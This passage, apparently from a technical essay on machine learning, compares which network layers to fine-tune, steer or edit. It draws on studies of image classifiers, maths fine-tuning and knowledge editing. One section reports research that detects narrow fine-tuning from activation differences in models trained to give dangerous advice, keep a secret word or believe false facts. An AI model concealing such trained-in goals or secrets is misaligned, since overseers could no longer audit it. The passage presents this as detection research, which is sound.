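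On CIFAR-10-C, the network scored 52.6% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning only its first block on 1,000 corrupted images raised this to 82.8%. Layers near the input can therefore be corrected after training, at least when the original training went normally.

A network with two layers shows why the best place depends on what changed. Let it compute $f(x) = v^{\top}\phi(Bx)$, where $B$ is the first layer, $v$ is the last, and $\phi$ replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a reversible distortion $A$ turns every input $x$ into $Ax$. Changing the first layer to $BA^{-1}$ undoes the distortion:

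$$v^{\top}\phi(BA^{-1}Ax) = v^{\top}\phi(Bx)$$

Changing only $v$ may not be enough, because $\phi(BAx)$ may have lost information needed for the answer. If instead every correct answer is multiplied by $t$, changing the last layer to $tv$ is enough. Changing only the first layer doesn't always work, because if all the weights in $v$ are positive and $t$ is negative, no choice of $B$ can produce the negative answers required.

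This explains why one layer can be enough, but not why training both should be worse. Lee and colleagues prove that tuning the whole network can damage what it has already learned when there are few new examples. Take a network with one hidden unit and no $\phi$, which computes $v(b_1x_1 + b_2x_2)$. The correct answer is $x_1 + x_2$, but in the original data $x_2$ was always zero, and training ended with $v = 1$, $b_1 = 1$ and $b_2 = 0$. Now fine-tune it on a single example with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$. If only the first layer learns, $b_2$ rises to 1 and the network is correct for every input. If both layers learn, gradient descent in very small steps ends at $v \approx 1.27$ and $b_2 \approx 0.79$. The network gets the new example right, since $1.27 \times 0.79 \approx 1$, but its output is now 27% too large whenever $x_2 = 0$. Co-adaptation is lost again, because $v$ has changed without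 a matching change in $b_1$.

Lee and colleagues also let networks adapt to damaged pictures without labels. They adjusted each network to make its predictions on altered copies of each test picture more confident, and kept the changes from one picture to the next. Accuracy on ImageNet-C was 46.5% without adaptation. Adapting all the layers reduced it to 1.8%, while adapting only the first block raised it to 49.0%.

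In another experiment, they added random noise to the weights of one part of a CIFAR-10 network, then compared tuning individual parts with tuning the whole network. With noise in the first block, accuracy reached 92.5% after tuning that block, 87.8% after tuning everything, and only 33.7% after tuning the last layer. With noise in the last layer, however, tuning the block below it worked as well as tuning the last layer itself (92.0% and 91.8%), so the damaged layer may not be the only good one to tune.

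### Misleading cues and the last layer

The Waterbirds task is to tell waterbirds from land birds. In the original training pictures, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the land birds against land, so a network can do well by looking at the background. CelebA has a similar link between hair colour and gender. Kirichenko and others (2022) found that retraining the last layer is enough to adapt to data with such a cue, and Lee and colleagues confirmed this with 400 pictures in which the cue did not help predict the label.

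Last-layer retraining works here only if the last hidden layer already contains usable features of the bird and the original output layer gives too much weight to the background. Similarly, post-trained language models could hold information about who wrote a text and still answer wrongly. But retraining the last layer can't supply a feature that the layers below don't compute, so it helps much less with damaged pictures.

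Tuning a single part is not always better. Its advantage on CIFAR-10-C shrank as the number of new pictures grew, and Lee and colleagues expect tuning more layers to work better when data are plentiful. The training method also matters. With plain stochastic gradient descent, tuning the last three blocks of a vision transformer on satellite photographs from a new region gave 44.9%, compared with 38.9% for tuning all layers. With a larger transformer and the AdamW optimiser, tuning all layers gave 52.9%, slightly more than tuning any part alone.

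### Two results on school mathematics

Two studies of language models seem to reach conflicting conclusions about which layers to train. Both use GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Zhao and colleagues, who had compared the base and tuned versions of OLMo 2 layer by layer, divided each model into five equal segments and trained some of the segments with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to each weight matrix.

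In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, training only the second fifth of the layers, counting from the input, gave 37.5% correct answers, compared with 28% for training all layers. In the 13-billion version, training the middle three fifths gave 30%, all layers 27%, and only the first fifth 22%. In the 32-billion version, training the second and third fifths gave 32%, all layers 29%, and only the first fifth 25%.

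Gurses, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DiaBlo*, trained Llama 3 8B. Their method divides each weight matrix into a grid of blocks and trains only the blocks on the diagonal. With a 64 × 64 grid, this is one weight in 64. When they confined training to a quarter of the 32 layers, accuracy was highest nearest the input:

| Layers trained | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| 0–7 | 60.67% |
| 8–15 | 58.92% |
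| 16–23 | 40.47% |
| 24–31 | 31.63% |

In a separate comparison of training methods, training diagonal blocks in every layer gave 67.68%. So in one study, the first layers look like the best place to train, and training all the layers is worse than training a well-chosen part. In the other, the first layers look like a bad place to train, and training all the layers is better.

The studies disagree partly because they divide the network differently. The second fifth of a network covers 20% to 40% of its depth. The two best quarters in the Llama table cover the first 50%, and layers 0–7 include the start of the second fifth. Both studies therefore find that training works well between 20% and 40% of depth. They differ only over the first fifth, which Gurses and colleagues never trained by itself.

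The studies also set different limits on how much each layer could change. Zhao and colleagues kept the total number of trainable weights nearly constant, so when they trained only a fifth of the layers, each had about five times as many trainable weights as when they trained all of them. Some of the benefit of their middle segments may come from these extra weights. Gurses and colleagues describe no such adjustment. Without one, training a quarter of the layers means training a quarter of the weights, which would favour training all the layers.

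Another reason for doubt is that the best score for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model was below the best score for the 7-billion-parameter one, although larger models are normally better at mathematics. Something in the training or testing probably lowered the scores, and a choice of layers that helps under those conditions may not help under better ones. The Llama results are more convincing in this respect because training all the layers worked well.

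Despite these differences, both studies find that training only the layers nearest the output works poorly. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, training the last fifth of the layers gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for training all of them. Zhao and colleagues also divided the layers of the 13-billion-parameter version into ten equal groups and tested it on ToxiGen, a dataset of hateful and harmless statements. Accuracy was 45.0% when they trained only the first group, 47.7% for the fifth and 38.2% for the last.

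Yet when every layer is trained, instruction tuning changes weights and activations most in the last layers. The amount of change is evidently a poor guide to which layers would be most useful to train on their own. This is probably because later layers can build on a change made early, while a change in the last quarter has few layers left to act on it. Solving a word problem takes several steps, so the number of layers left should matter more for mathematics than for renumbering the classes of an image classifier.

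Zhao and colleagues also argue that training the middle layers preserves more of what the model learned in pretraining. Their evidence is perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction loss, on two sets of instructions. On one set, the 13-billion-parameter model's perplexity was 14.54 after training middle segments and 14.70 after training all layers. The difference is only about 1%, and perplexity on instructions does not directly test knowledge from pretraining.

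### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on one narrow subject can leave traces in a model's activations even when the input is unrelated to that subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studied 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents, while others had learned to give dangerous advice, keep a word secret or prefer cats.

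The researchers ran each model and its version from before the fine-tuning on 10,000 ordinary web texts. At the middle layer, they averaged the difference in activations separately for each of the first five token positions $j$:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_j(x) - h^{\text{before}}_j(x)\right)$$

To interpret this vector, they converted it into tokens, mainly by inserting it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word. For a model trained on false baking advice, the tokens included "culinary". They also steered the tuned model by adding a multiple of the vector to its activations while it wrote. When steered this way and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the same baking model began a text on baking cakes.

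An AI agent that saw these results and could ask the model five questions identified the general subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for an agent that could ask 50 questions but did not see the results.

The mark seems to be a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by always making words about baking more likely. When Minder and colleagues removed the change along this direction in three small models, all three became worse at predicting the training documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary text.

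Adding one ordinary text for every ten training documents made the traces much weaker, but it could also make the model learn the false facts less well. Broad training as a chat assistant left little or no such trace, so the method would probably reveal much less about an ordinary assistant than about these experimental models.

The traces are also better evidence about recent learning than about early learning. Minder and colleagues repeated part of the test with the original pretrained model as the comparison, so the difference included all of the post-training as well as the narrow fine-tuning. The agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning about as well as before, so the last and narrowest stage of training still stood out over the much broader stage before it.

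### Why reading and steering favour different depths

Minder and colleagues compared vectors from 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the depth of two small models, using three sets of false facts. Steering with the middle-layer vector produced text most like the training documents, while the tokens they read from the vector were clearest at the last layer.

The output step of a language model explains much of this. Leaving out the rescaling, adding a vector $\alpha\bar{\delta}$ to the last layer's activations $h_L$ changes the token scores to

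$$W_U(h_L + \alpha\bar{\delta}) = W_Uh_L + \alpha W_U\bar{\delta}$$

The added term $\alpha W_U\bar{\delta}$ changes each token's score by a fixed amount, so it is easy to see which tokens it favours. But it favours the same tokens at every position. If it raises the score of "cake" by 3, the odds of "cake" against any token whose score stays the same become about 20 times higher, even where the sentence needs a verb. A vector added at the middle layer is harder to interpret as words, but half of the network can still combine it with the context, so a vector that steers towards baking can lead to a sentence about it.

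In *Interpretable LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering* (2025), several methods for making a model refuse harmful requests also worked best in the middle layers, at about layers 8 to 13. In these comparisons, as in those of Minder and colleagues, each vector was computed from the layer where it was applied. A weak result near the input could therefore mean that the early layer gave a poor vector, not that it is a poor place to add one.

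A layer where probes work well can also be a poor place to steer. In *Stories in Space* (2026), the researchers chose layer 9 because linear probes for all their subjects worked about as well there as anywhere. Steering at that layer alone did not change the model's behaviour. Later probes showed that the effect of steering disappeared within a few layers, which the researchers attribute to self-repair, the tendency of later layers to compensate for a disturbance. When they steered a range of layers, the effect lasted to the output. This fits the deletion experiments, in which later layers often made up for a missing one.

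Sometimes an intervention comes after the information has moved elsewhere in the model. *Line of Sight* (2025) describes a model that answers questions about pictures by processing image tokens together with text. Steering the image tokens had less effect in later layers. Setting them all to zero was catastrophic in the early layers but made almost no difference to the coherence of the output after layer 12, apparently because the rest of the model had already received the information it used from them. Changing an image token after that point has little effect, even if a probe can still read information from it.

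### Editing a fact somewhere else

Knowledge editing, in which researchers alter a few weights to replace one fact with another, provides the most direct test of whether finding information in a network helps to change it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) located 652 facts in GPT-J, a language model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, and then tried to overwrite them.

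They located the facts with a method called causal tracing. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. With random noise added to the tokens for "The Space Needle", the probability falls to 0.001. The experimenter then copies activations from a few neighbouring MLPs in the undisturbed run into the noisy one and measures how much of the loss they restore:

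$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{intact}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

If the copied activations restored the probability to 0.462, the effect would be 0.5. A layer with a large effect seems to store the fact, or at least to pass it on.

Hase and colleagues overwrote facts with ROME, a method that changes one weight matrix in the MLP of a chosen layer so that the model gives a new, false answer. They scored each edit by how much the probability of that answer rose, as a share of the largest possible rise. If a fact's location mattered for editing it, edits should have succeeded most at the layers where tracing had found the fact. But the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, and close to zero at most other layers.

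The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. The 94.7% probably reflects mainly how badly edits work at the last layer, since the average score was above 96% at every other tested layer. When nearly all edits succeed, there is also little variation left for tracing to predict. However, Hase and colleagues found the same lack of connection between tracing and edit success with other editing methods, success measures, models and datasets, so ROME's high success rate is unlikely to fully explain it.

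They also changed the editing task to make it more like tracing. In the closest version, the edit had to restore the correct answer to a prompt with a noisy subject. Tracing results then helped predict editing success, but the choice of layer still mattered far more. Always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer for each fact.

Tracing placed many facts in layers 16 to 20, yet an edit at layer 6 could change the model's answer. A plausible reason is that an edit can override the old fact without removing it. The edit may add a strong signal for the new answer that later layers carry forward in place of the old one. Tracing is used to find where the old fact has its effect, which isn't necessarily the only place where an edit can override it. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the old fact has been erased.

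This objection applies to more than editing facts. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of practical uses of research on model internals, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe first locating the responsible component and then changing it. They note that researchers usually follow a probe with a causal test, which guards against choosing a layer whose information the model doesn't use. This doesn't answer the objection from Hase and colleagues, because causal tracing is already a causal test. To find out where an intervention works, researchers need to try it at several depths, as Lee and colleagues did with held-out pictures.

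A cheaper guide may be possible for fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues calculated the size of each layer's gradient relative to the size of its weights:

$$\text{relative gradient} = \frac{\lVert g \rVert}{\lVert \theta \rVert}$$

Layers with a larger ratio received a higher learning rate. In the networks with added noise, this method identified the damaged part. On the seven real and artificial changes in the data, it matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning, but it never did clearly better than tuning only the best single part, and on CIFAR-Flip it was 6.1 points worse. Unlike a probe or a trace, which measfures what a layer already contains, the ratio measures what needs to change for the new data.

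Freezing all but a few layers also determines in advance where training can change the model, because only the unfrozen weights can be updated. In the method of Gurses and colleagues, a layer with input $X$ and original weights $W_0$ computes $XW_0 + XD$, where $D$ contains everything the fine-tuning has added, so deleting $D$ restores the original model exactly. This locates the change but not the whole skill, which still depends on the frozen layers. Deleting $D$ can't remove anything the model learned before fine-tuning.
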